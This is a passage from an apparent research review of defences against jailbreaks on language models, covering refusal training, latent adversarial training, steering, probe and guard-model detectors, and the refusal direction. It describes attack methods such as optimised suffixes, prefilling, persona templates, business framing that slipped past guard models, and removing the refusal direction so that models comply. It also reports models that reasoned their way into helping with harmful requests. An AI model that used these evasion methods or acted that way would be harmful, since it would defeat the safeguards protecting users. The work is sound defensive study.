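Models trained on the mixed set rejected fewer human-written jailbreaks than models trained on plain requests, even though the mixed set included such jailbreaks. The shortfall came from two models, DeepSeek and OpenChat, and disappeared when the team used 120 training examples instead of 30. With only 30 examples, the result may depend heavily on which ones the team chose. The team repeated the mixed run with other random seeds and got a similar average, but didn't repeat the runs on the other three sets, so the ranking of the four is uncertain.

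### How new the attacks were

All eight kinds of jailbreak in the test were new to the models trained on plain requests, and seven were new to those trained on human-written jailbreaks. Seven also counted as new for the models trained on GCG suffixes, but five of these were other optimised strings, including a version of GCG that uses one suffix for many requests.

Six of the nine kinds of test prompt add an optimised string to a harmful request that stays readable, and a seventh is the plain request alone. Only the other two, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR, regularly put the request inside a story or pretext, and no category is built around translation or ciphers. The overall average therefore mostly measures resistance to attacks that leave the harmful request x readable. According to the harm-recognition account, these should be the easiest to resist.

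The defence also did worse when attackers could target it directly. After training on plain requests, the models rejected 88.9% of GCG attacks optimised against them and 81.5% of PAIR attacks refined against them, still well above the undefended rates of 69.5% and 48.9%.

Before the defence was applied, four of the five models already refused at least 93% of plain harmful requests, and the fifth, OpenChat, refused 69%. The team also based the refusals in the training data on ones the models already gave. The defence therefore made an existing behaviour more common, and the experiment can't show whether training on plain requests would be enough to make a model robust if it had never learned to refuse.

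### Fifty examples of reasoning about safety

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about whether a request breaks its safety rules. In principle, the model then doesn't need to recognise the jailbreak technique used in the request. But attackers later found ways to exploit the reasoning itself, and *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes models with this kind of training as still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks.

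Yong and Bach found that chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests often stopped refusing after further training on mathematics or code. The resulting models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and some used that reasoning to justify helping. When asked how to steal credit card details from a shop, one supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the prompt suggested this.

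To prevent this, Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to a set of 1,000 science and puzzle problems. The safety examples used plain harmful requests. They then retrained Qwen 2.5 7B and a Llama 3 8B model on the combined set. The table gives the attack success rate, counting any answer with at least one useful harmful detail as a success.

| Model | Plain requests | Adaptive attack | Past tense | Prefilled answer | WildJailbreak |
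|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning only | 80.2% | 85.4% | 88.6% | 92.1% | 90.7% |
| Qwen, with safety examples | 4.9% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 19.7% |
| Llama, reasoning only | 81.7% | 87.2% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| Llama, with safety examples | 8.1% | 16.7% | 17.2% | 14.4% | 24.6% |

The adaptive attack searches for a prompt that works on the target, and prefilling writes the start of the model's answer for it. WildJailbreak is a large collection of jailbreaks using thousands of tactics. Fifty plain examples clearly helped against all of these, but least against WildJailbreak. Training on the full set of 1,000 safety examples barely changed that. A Llama model trained this way still failed on 21.4% of WildJailbreak prompts. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning data should include attacks as well as plain requests.

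The recommendation is reasonable, though the table supports it only modestly. WildJailbreak contains different harmful requests from the other four tests, so the tactics may not be the only reason for its higher success rate. For Qwen, that rate was only about three points above the past-tense attack's. RECAP, a method that trains models on flawed reasoning, lowered the WildJailbreak rate to 11.3%, which suggests that the training procedure matters as well as the prompts.

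The comparison also leaves out the original Qwen and Llama models. The original Qwen refused almost all plain harmful requests, but the reasoning training made it refuse fewer. If the original also resisted, say, 80% of the jailbreaks, the 50 examples may only have preserved that resistance.

### Simulating a jailbreak inside the model

Another way to avoid training on jailbreak text is to work on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it processes a prompt. Circuit breakers, a 2024 method, trained models to divert the activations that lead to harmful text, whatever the prompt. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* that models with circuit breakers often produce repetitive or meaningless output. This blocks the harmful answer, but a refusal would be much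 better.

Latent adversarial training goes further by simulating the attack and then training against it.

1. The researcher gives the model a plain harmful request that it would normally refuse.
2. At a chosen layer, the researcher adds a vector v to the activations h, so that the next layer receives h + λv instead, where λ sets the strength of the disturbance. The researcher looks for a v that makes the model comply.
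3. With the disturbance still in place, training adjusts the model's weights to make a refusal more probable.
4. The model also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
5. The researcher finds new disturbances for the updated model and repeats the process.

The disturbance simulates a jailbreak without anyone having to write one. A real jailbreak prompt also works by changing what the later layers receive. Training also updates the attacks as the model changes, as in the adversarial training of image classifiers.

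Researchers choose v in several ways. Targeted methods look for the v that makes one particular harmful answer most probable. Others remove whatever distinguishes the activations of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. Yi and colleagues compare 128 requests of each kind and subtract only the components that differ most consistently. They also found that this kind of training makes models refuse harmless questions that look harmful, so they added a correction that shifts such questions towards ordinary ones when the model is in use.

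To get more varied failures than these methods produce, Chen and colleagues, in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, learn 64 disturbances together. Their method adds each one at layer 10 and measures c_k, the average change that disturbance k causes at layer 20 over eight harmful requests. It then maximises

‖C‖_* , where C = [c_1, …, c_64]

This quantity, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of C. It grows when the changes are large and when they point in different directions. Two identical changes of length 1 give about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2.

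In one run, 17% of the model's answers were harmful under the initial random disturbances. From the second step of the search onwards, between 62% and 72% were harmful. Some of the learned disturbances made the model answer in code, some in another language, and some in character, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The search evidently found ways of complying that the model already had.

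### How many disturbances, and how different

Chen and colleagues tested their method on seven attacks and scored each answer up to 100 for how much harmful help it gave. For Qwen 2.5 7B, their method lowered the average score from 29.4 to 4.1, while targeted training lowered it to 10.2. Their method also raised over-refusal from 5.6% to 12.5%, less than the increase to 21.5% with targeted training. On Llama 3 8B, their method raised over-refusal from 10.0% to 19.5%.

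Four earlier methods each lowered Qwen's score on translated requests from 15.8 to about 6. On CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as an encrypted coding problem, they lowered it only from 23.3 to between 18.9 and 20.2, while the new method lowered it to 6.3. Disturbances that cause one kind of failure therefore protected well against translation but little against encryption, and more varied disturbances helped with both.

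Chen and colleagues then looked for the cause by training Qwen in four ways that differed only in the disturbances.

| Disturbances in training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Fastest to fit the training data, but the most vulnerable |
| One, aimed at a fixed harmful answer | Somewhat less vulnerable |
| The 64 least similar of 512 | Much more robust |
| All 512 | About as robust as with 64 |

They take this as causal evidence that covering different failures matters, rather than the number of disturbances. Since 64 disturbances worked as well as 512, most of the 512 were redundant. But the experiment didn't test 64 similar disturbances, or 64 chosen at random. If either set had worked as well, that would suggest that the number matters instead, at least up to 64. Their separate test of different numbers is consistent with that possibility, since robustness improved most between 16 and 64 disturbances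 and only slightly after that.

The model trained without disturbances counts against the claim that plain requests are enough. It learned from plain harmful requests and refusals, much as in the plain-request run of *AttentionSwitch*, yet it remained vulnerable. One likely reason is that Qwen already refused most such requests, so ordinary fine-tuning could make it more confident in refusing them without changing how it treated disguised requests. Rescaling attention heads allows far fewer kinds of change, so it may have been harder to improve on plain requests without also changing how the model treated disguised ones. This explanation is speculative, and the two studies also used different models and attacks, but it agrees with what Han and colleagues found when they changed the training procedure and kept the prompts the same.

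Earlier in 2026, the same research group studied steering, a related defence that adjusts a model's activations during use without changing its weights. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained an existing steering method, AlphaSteer, on a growing list of attack families. The table shows the harmfulness scores of a Mistral 7B model, with the families used in training in bold.

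| GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8.78** | 35.78 | 27.13 | 38.47 | 41.26 | 18.80 |
| **8.12** | **1.89** | 24.39 | 37.45 | 38.38 | 16.67 |
| **8.43** | **1.52** | **4.21** | 35.66 | 36.72 | 16.38 |
| **8.22** | **1.84** | **3.40** | **7.77** | **7.20** | **6.75** |

Adding an attack family to the training almost eliminated that attack but did very little to reduce the others. Chen and colleagues conclude that supervised steering mostly memorises corrections for the attacks it has seen. The results fit this conclusion, but the table has no undefended scores. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, the undefended Mistral 7B scored 74.67 on AutoDAN, 65.49 on TAP, 51.34 on GPTFuzz and 40.59 on FewShot. If those figures apply here, training on GCG alone had already cut the scores on these four unseen attacks by about half. The first family seems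 to give a general benefit, and each later one a benefit specific to that family. Unfortunately, the group added PAIR and TAP together. They are closely related, so adding only one would have tested transfer between similar attacks.

The group instead trained a steering method on simulated jailbreaks. The training searched for disturbances that made the model comply with harmful requests and that the current steering could not correct, then updated the steering to correct them while leaving harmless requests alone. It used no jailbreak prompts, yet brought most attack success rates below 5% across three models and six attack families.

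Adding more simulated disturbances also brought diminishing returns. On Llama 3 8B, an average of 62 out of 128 disturbances (48%) succeeded on a given request, compared with 148 out of 512 (29%). The disturbances also became more alike as their number grew. The other two models followed the same pattern. This kind of search may be able to find only a fairly limited number of distinct ways for a model to fail, which would explain why 64 disturbances did as well as 512 in the later study. Real jailbreaks may involve other kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding a fixed vector explores only simple changes to the activations, and that jailbreaks probably cause more complicated ones.

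### Recognising harm or recovering old lessons

There are two main explanations for why training on plain harmful requests protects a model against jailbreaks. The training may strengthen the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, in which case the model needs no knowledge of attacks. Or the developer's earlier safety training may have included jailbreaks, and a little more practice at refusing restores what the model learned from them. In that case, the model does rely on templates or techniques, but it learned them from data the researchers never saw.

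*AttentionSwitch* only strengthens or weakens existing signals, so whatever the models used to detect the attacks must have been there beforehand. It could have been a learned representation of harmful content or of familiar jailbreak patterns, so the method's success fits both explanations.

The models that gained most are better evidence for harm recognition. OpenChat started out weakest, rejecting 43% of the test prompts, which suggests that it had the least safety training to recover. Fifteen plain requests raised its rate to 93%, the same as DeepSeek's, which had started at 62%. Vicuna 13B v1.5's developers are very unlikely to have trained it on GCG or PAIR attacks, because it came out in August 2023, only weeks after GCG and two months before PAIR. It still went from rejecting 72% of GCG attacks to 95%, and from 47% of PAIR attacks to 99%. Its training data could have included role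 play and persuasion like PAIR's from other sources, but is much less likely to have included strings like GCG's.

*TRIDENT* supports the same conclusion. Its base model had no safety training to recover, yet it became more resistant to persona attacks after training on corpora with little role play. This evidence isn't conclusive, because pretraining data can include discussions of jailbreaks, but it makes recovery of earlier training unlikely to explain most of the effect.

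However, noticing harm can't be enough by itself to make a model refuse, as the results from Timm and colleagues also suggested. When Yong and Bach asked their reasoning models to label the harmful requests as safe or unsafe, the models got 95–99% right, but they gave harmful answers to 60–95% of the same requests. Retraining on fifty examples brought back most of the refusals, although the models can't have needed to learn what was harmful. In about 37% of the retrained Qwen's safe answers, the reasoning still made excuses for the user, but the model refused anyway. It seems to have learned mainly to act on its judgement that a request is harmful.

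A researcher could further separate the two explanations by testing a technique invented after the model's release in two versions, one that leaves the request readable and one that hides it. If training on plain requests strengthens harm recognition, it should help substantially against the readable version and much less against the hidden one. If it only revives earlier training, it should help against neither. CodeChameleon is the closest technique so far to the hidden version, and training with a single kind of disturbance barely helped against it. Training on plain requests therefore looks like a good defence when the model can easily read the request, but it is unproven when the model has to decode the request first.

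## Classifiers and probes tested on unfamiliar attacks

Many developers also put a separate detector in front of a chat model to flag dangerous prompts. Some detectors are guard models, which are language models, and others are probes, small classifiers trained on the activations of a larger model. Testing a detector doesn't require a judge, because it outputs a label instead of an answer. Training a simple probe takes minutes, so researchers can retrain it many times and leave out a different set of attacks each time. Doing the same with a chat model would take a lot of compute.

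### Why a random split rewards memorised wording

Researchers usually pool several datasets, train the detector on a random 80% of the prompts and test it on the other 20%. Suppose one of the datasets contains 1,000 jailbreaks made from 20 templates, with 50 prompts per template. The chance that all 50 prompts from any given template land in the test set is 0.2^50, which is effectively zero. The detector will therefore have seen every template in training, so a detector that only memorised the 20 templates would catch all of these jailbreaks in the test set.

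A classifier or probe can use an even easier shortcut when one dataset contains only attacks and another contains only office emails. Any feature that separates the two datasets, such as an email header, then also gives the right label.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed that a classifier can score well on a random split just by counting words and short phrases. Most of its naive Bayes classifiers, which use only those counts, scored above 95% at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes trained on the activations of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models scored above 98%, but this test could not show whether they also relied on word counts.

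A leave-one-dataset-out test is harder to pass this way. With K datasets, the researcher trains K detectors, each on all the datasets but one, and tests each on the dataset left out. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a password. Fomin merged two of the password datasets, which left 17 to hold out. Six of the 17 contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so a detector could use dataset identity as a shortcut. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset from a model's activations 89.1% of the time.

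### How far scores fall

Fomin's main measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses. The probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with each dataset left out in turn, so it ranked a pair of prompts in the wrong order about 22 times as often in the second test. Across four models from three families, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

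Part of the drop may come from the way Fomin combined the results. The overall figure compares scores from 17 classifiers, and a score of 0.7 might not mean the same thing for each of them. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On the password attacks, the Llama probe was right 99.5% of the time when its training data included other prompts from the same source, and 79.4% of the time when it didn't, though the two figures use different samples of prompts. On another dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. Datasets that contained only one kind of prompt don't explain the whole drop either, since a comparison on five mixed datasets still found a gap of 12.5 points.

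Wang and colleagues used much narrower training data and found much larger failures. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, then tested it on two other harmful datasets. The better of their two probes for Llama 3.1 8B flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, both collections of harmful requests. A probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of HarmBench.

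Fomin's probe for the same Llama model flagged 90.8% of AdvBench after training on 16 other datasets. This may not support the diversity account, because one of the 16 was HarmBench, the dataset most similar to AdvBench. When Fomin left out both, accuracy across the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, even though the probe still trained on 15 varied datasets. The lower figure is not far above the results Wang and colleagues got from two training datasets. Coverage of plain harmful requests seems to have mattered more than variety, although the two studies used different classifiers and different amounts of data.

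The same comparison gave a different result for jailbreaks. Fomin held out two datasets together, one mostly of role play and instructions to ignore rules, the other of jailbreaks in several languages. Accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 70.8% when each was held out separately. Training on one dataset had therefore not helped much with the other, roughly as the primitives account would predict for different techniques. However, Fomin's mixed datasets also contained jailbreaks, including role play, and apparently stayed in the training data throughout.

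A dataset left out of training may differ from the training data in subject, length and formatting as well as in attack technique, so leaving it out doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar technique. The results can also depend heavily on which model supplies the activations. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the output of software tools, out of the training data, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe for Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

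### Whether the new prompts were also harder

Guard models are released already trained, usually on data that outsiders can't inspect, so a researcher can't leave out a dataset and retrain them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, instead compared the accuracy of ten guard models on public prompts and newly written ones. Of the 1,445 prompts, 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, and Young concludes that it generalised best.

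But about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard model that labels nearly everything safe would do much better on the public set without having memorised anything.

Young's totals of 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts make it possible to correct for this. (The paper's counts by source add up to 100 more prompts, but its accuracy figures fit these totals.) The last two columns below are estimates for harmful prompts alone, assuming that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless ones in general. The table covers the nine models for which Young gives separate public and new scores.

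| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts (estimate) | Harmful new prompts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
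| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Most of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point loss disappears after accounting for the mix of prompts. It missed most harmful prompts, whether they were public or new. Qwen3Guard's loss grows slightly, so the mix of prompts can't explain it. Chance can't explain it either, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points.

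Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small loss is weak evidence that it is a good classifier, because it handled only about half of the harmful public prompts correctly and its score could not drop as far. It also wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it.

The new prompts seem to have been harder. The harmful public prompts included blunt requests, such as one for malware that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. Young wrote many of the new ones to sound like ordinary professional questions, with 47 presented as research and 28 as business. Across all the models, the error rate on the business prompts was 96.8%. In one example, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. In another, the user asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people might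 ask for innocent reasons. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but some prompts that Young counts as missed attacks may not deserve a refusal.

Young suggests that the guard models may have trained on the public benchmarks, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it. If the models had simply memorised public templates, they should have caught DAN and other older jailbreaks easily. But a public collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023 got past the ten models 45.9% of the time on average, and the 291 prompts that at least seven models got wrong were mostly role-play jailbreaks such as DAN and requests framed as research.

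Young could separate novelty from difficulty by swapping the styles of the public and new requests. Rewriting the public requests as business questions would test the effect of the framing, and writing new requests as bluntly as the public ones would test the effect of novelty. If Qwen3Guard failed only on the business questions, the problem would be that the technique was unfamiliar. If it also failed on the blunt new requests, memorisation would become much more likely.

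### Which cues the probes used

Fomin looked for the source of the drop with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. Fomin trained a classifier on them and gave each feature j a retention score:

r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

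Here w_j is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on every dataset, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when training omits dataset i. A score near 1 means the feature keeps its importance whichever dataset the researcher removes. A score near or below zero means its usefulness depends on one dataset.

Fomin treated features that scored below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama 3.1 8B were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 for Gemma 3 27B. Llama's share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling from 28% to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like real signs of an attack until Fomin removed the relevant dataset.

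But removing all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 point, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts caused the drop. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. This made the probe 1.75 points less accurate on unseen datasets, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. Information about a prompt's dataset seems to overlap with information about whether the prompt is an attack, which would make the shortcut hard to remove after training.

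Wang and colleagues got a clearer answer by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. Probes that had scored about 99% on the original requests classified the edited ones as harmless only 8% to 37% of the time. When GPT-4o reworded some of the edited requests without changing their meaning, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes must therefore have been relying largely on sentence structure.

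The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The overall pattern was similar with activations from other layers and with other types of classifier.

The instructions asked GPT-4o for replacements that resembled the harmful words, and one of the examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Some of the edited requests were probably odd English, and rewording them may have fixed that as well as changing their structure, but odd wording seems unlikely to explain such a large effect.

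The training data also made it easy for the probes to rely on sentence structure, because each probe was trained on only one harmful dataset and one harmless one. For example, the harmless Alpaca dataset consists of instructions, while one of the harmful datasets consists of forbidden questions. A probe trained on these two might have learned to flag questions, which would help explain why the probes trained on the forbidden questions missed at least 84% of AdvBench, whose requests are mostly commands.

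Better training data can make a probe rely more on content. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a probe to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. On harmful and harmless prompts matched for wording and sentence structure, it had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.54 for a probe that could use only surface features. When they held out whole categories of XSTest prompts, the average AUC was still about 0.95, though it fell to 0.78 on the hardest category. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because a probe will use sentence structure if the training data makes structure informative.

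### Harmless requests in jailbreak templates

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether their detector was reacting to jailbreak templates. At first, it flagged 78% of harmless requests placed inside templates. After they added requests like these to the training data, labeled as harmless, the rate fell to 0%.

A simple classifier shows why this can work. In naive Bayes, the presence of a template T adds

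log [ P(T | harmful) / P(T | harmless) ]

to the evidence that a prompt is harmful. If half of the harmful training prompts contain a template but only 1% of the harmless ones do, this adds log 50, or about 3.9, which is enough to outweigh a lot of evidence that the request itself is innocent. If half of the harmless prompts contain a template too, it adds nothing. Bosco and Srinivasan's probe works differently, but it faced a similar change, because their training set contained both harmful and harmless requests in templates.

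A detector could also score 0.00 by ignoring everything inside a template, but there is good indirect evidence that this one still caught harmful requests. Bosco and Srinivasan used it to switch on a defence that pushes a model's activations towards refusal. On Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, the defence reduced attack success from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that dictate the start of the answer, from 81.5% to 30.0% for role play, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing. Leaving the defence on for every prompt gave the same three rates, so the detector must have fired on nearly all the attacks that the defence could stop. The model refused 12% of harmless XSTest prompts when the detector controlled the defence, the same as with no defence, compared with 86% when the defence was always on.

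Training on wrapped harmless prompts solved the problem at only one of the two places where a detector can read the activations of Zamba2, a hybrid of two model designs. Falcon-Mamba's detector also wrongly flagged 21% of unfamiliar harmless prompts from the hard subset of OR-Bench, so it hadn't become good at recognising harmless requests in general.

On another model, RWKV-6, the detector fired on every plain harmful request in the test but on none of the same requests inside a DAN-style persona. A detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B and mapped onto RWKV-6's activations failed in the same way, so the problem was probably not specific to one badly trained probe. A template can evidently cause false alarms in one detector and hide harmful requests from another.

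The fall from 0.78 to 0.00 shows that the detector fired on templates because of its training data, and that probes don't inevitably do so. It doesn't show whether the first version had learned the wording of those templates or the techniques behind them. Rewording the templates, as in the six-primitive example, would help distinguish the two. It would also test the repair, because if the repaired detector fired on the reworded templates, it would only have learned to ignore particular texts.

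### A detector that never sees the wording

In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a detector called AdvGuard to stop users from stealing a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each family in turn. AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the omitted family's attacks with no false alarms, and its lowest rate for any family was 99.90%.

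The part of AdvGuard that they tested this way works on a series of queries from one user.

1. It compares each new query with the earlier ones and links it to the most similar, provided the similarity is above a threshold.
2. Unrelated questions mostly stay unlinked, while an attacker who keeps rephrasing a request produces a growing cluster.
3. Once a cluster has at least 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its links add up to an unusually high total.
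4. A classifier examines suspicious clusters. It receives the strength of each link and the pattern of connections, but not the words.

AdvGuard's classifier can't memorise a template because it receives no words. The four attack families differ a good deal in wording, at least to a detector that reads one prompt at a time. Meta's detector, Prompt Guard 2, caught over 90% of the queries from two of the families, about 57% from a third and only about 35% from the fourth. But all four produce many similar queries in pursuit of the same goal, which is what AdvGuard measures.

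The shared goal probably helps, because requests for a hidden prompt tend to be similar across methods. Repeated rephrasing may matter more. PromptFuzz, one of the four methods, varies prompts to test for prompt injection generally, and AdvGuard caught all of its attacks too. In terms of the primitives account, the held-out families look more like new wordings of one familiar technique than four different ones. A jailbreak that works on the first attempt would leave no cluster for AdvGuard to detect.

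AdvGuard also has a component that reads each prompt separately, which is closer to how the other detectors work. By itself, this component caught only 69% of attacks in one test and at least 95% in another that used different collections of attacks. However, Nayan and colleagues had trained it on a broad range of prompt-theft data, and neither test held out a family of attacks. The 99.98% figure is therefore weak evidence of whether a detector can recognise an unfamiliar attack from its text.

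### From detectors to refusals

A probe may fail to use information that the chat model has. When Wang and colleagues asked three of their models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time, including on the two datasets where probes had missed most of the harmful requests. The probes' failures are therefore poor evidence that the models themselves rely on sentence structure. But Wang and colleagues reported these answers only for ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, so the models might have made some of the same mistakes on the edited requests.

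A good detector doesn't guarantee refusals either. Yong and Bach's reasoning models labelled nearly all harmful requests correctly but still answered most of them. Bosco and Srinivasan found that amplifying the direction inside a model that best detected harm did not control refusal, and they had to calculate a different direction to do so. A probe might therefore generalise well to new attacks while the model's refusals do not, or the other way round.

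Guard models are more similar to refusal-trained chat models than probes are, because they are language models fine-tuned on labelled prompts. Young's results are therefore more relevant to refusal training than the probe results, but they are harder to interpret because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the guard models were trained on. A guard model also only has to choose a label, while a chat model has to remain useful in all the other conversations it was trained for.

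The finding about templates is the most likely to carry over to refusal training, because there too the training data can be such that only the harmful requests come in templates. This was true of the Egida training set, so a model trained on it could have learned the same shortcut as Bosco and Srinivasan's first detector without the published results showing it. Developers of chat models can use the same repair, but it failed at one of Zamba2's two sites, which is a reason to test the finished model as well.

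## What happens inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds

If the primitives account is right, a trained model's activations should contain features for attack techniques. Attack success rates are only indirect evidence of such features, so researchers also search the activations for them, usually in three steps.

1. They record the activations that many prompts produce and train a probe to predict something from them, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed.
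2. They test the probe on an attack family missing from its training data. If it still works, the attacks probably have something in common inside the model.
3. They change the activations in the direction the probe has found and check whether the model behaves differently.

Without the last step, a probe shows only that the activations contain some information. The model may never use it.

### The refusal direction

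In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a study of defences that read activations, restates their calculation. For a given layer, the refusal direction is

r = (1/|H|) Σ h(p) − (1/|B|) Σ h(p)

where h(p) is the list of activations at the last token of prompt p. The first sum runs over a set H of harmful prompts and the second over a set B of harmless ones. If a toy model had two activations, and they averaged (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, r would be (3, 0).

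Researchers then scale r to length 1, which gives r̂, and either add a multiple of it to the activations or remove it:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

In the toy model, removing the direction sets the first activation to zero and leaves the second unchanged. In 13 open-weight chat models, removing the direction made them answer harmful requests without much loss of general ability, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

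This is strong causal evidence about refusal, but the prompts used to define r include no jailbreaks. The model must have some way of refusing under all four accounts, so finding the mechanism doesn't favour any of them.

Researchers also define the refusal direction in different ways. Arditi and colleagues compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, while *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't. A successful jailbreak would be grouped with the harmful prompts in the first comparison and with the non-refused prompts in the second.

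A single direction may also control some refusals more than others. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusals in conversation with refusals that involve software tools. Removing more and more of the same refusal direction broke the tool refusals first in every model where both kinds broke down.

### Probes that fail on new attacks

The best-known evidence that jailbreaks work in different ways comes from Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which presumably include the 300 prompts with no attack applied. For each of five models, they trained probes to predict from the model's activations on the prompt whether the attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks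 that can detect more complicated patterns.

When the training and test sets contained the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training set in turn. The probes' average accuracy was 74–79% for Ministral 8B, which had little safety training, but only 41–64% for the other four models. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

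The probes could have failed on new attacks even if every jailbreak worked in the same way. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack worked 4% of the time and the best one 40%, so a probe could predict success fairly well just by recognising the attack, which wouldn't help with an attack it hadn't been trained on. Testing whether a probe can tell successes from failures within one attack would help rule out this explanation.

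Accuracy is also a poor measure here. The probes were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, but each held-out set seems to have contained all 300 prompts for one attack. On Llama 3.2 3B, no attack worked more than 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been at least 86% accurate. The probes averaged 55–64%, evidently because they predicted far too many successes. They may still have ranked the prompts well but used the wrong threshold for predicting success. AUC, which Fomin used for detectors, would test this because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

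Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' behaviour. For a linear probe with weights w, they added αw to the middle layer's activations h to encourage compliance, or subtracted it to discourage compliance. For the neural network probes, they adjusted h step by step to move the probe's prediction towards a chosen value. They limited the size of the changes to protect the models' scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test.

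They tried these changes on 100 plain harmful requests. The table gives the percentage that the models answered, averaged over all five.

| Change to the model | Towards compliance | Towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Guided by a linear probe | 27.8 | 15.2 |
| Guided by a one-layer neural network | 41.0 | 4.8 |

The probes had therefore found something that affects behaviour. But it can't have been specific to an attack technique, because the requests in this test used none. At least part of what the probes learned from jailbreaks also applies to ordinary refusals, which fits poorly with the claim that each attack has its own mechanism. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not detect.

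### A direction that weakens other attacks

This experiment didn't test whether a change learned from one attack can stop another. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had already done so with a simpler method. For each type of jailbreak j, they calculated a jailbreak vector

v_j = (1/|D|) Σ [h(x with jailbreak j) − h(x)]

where the sum runs over a set D of harmful requests x. It is the average change that the jailbreak makes to the activations at the end of the instruction.

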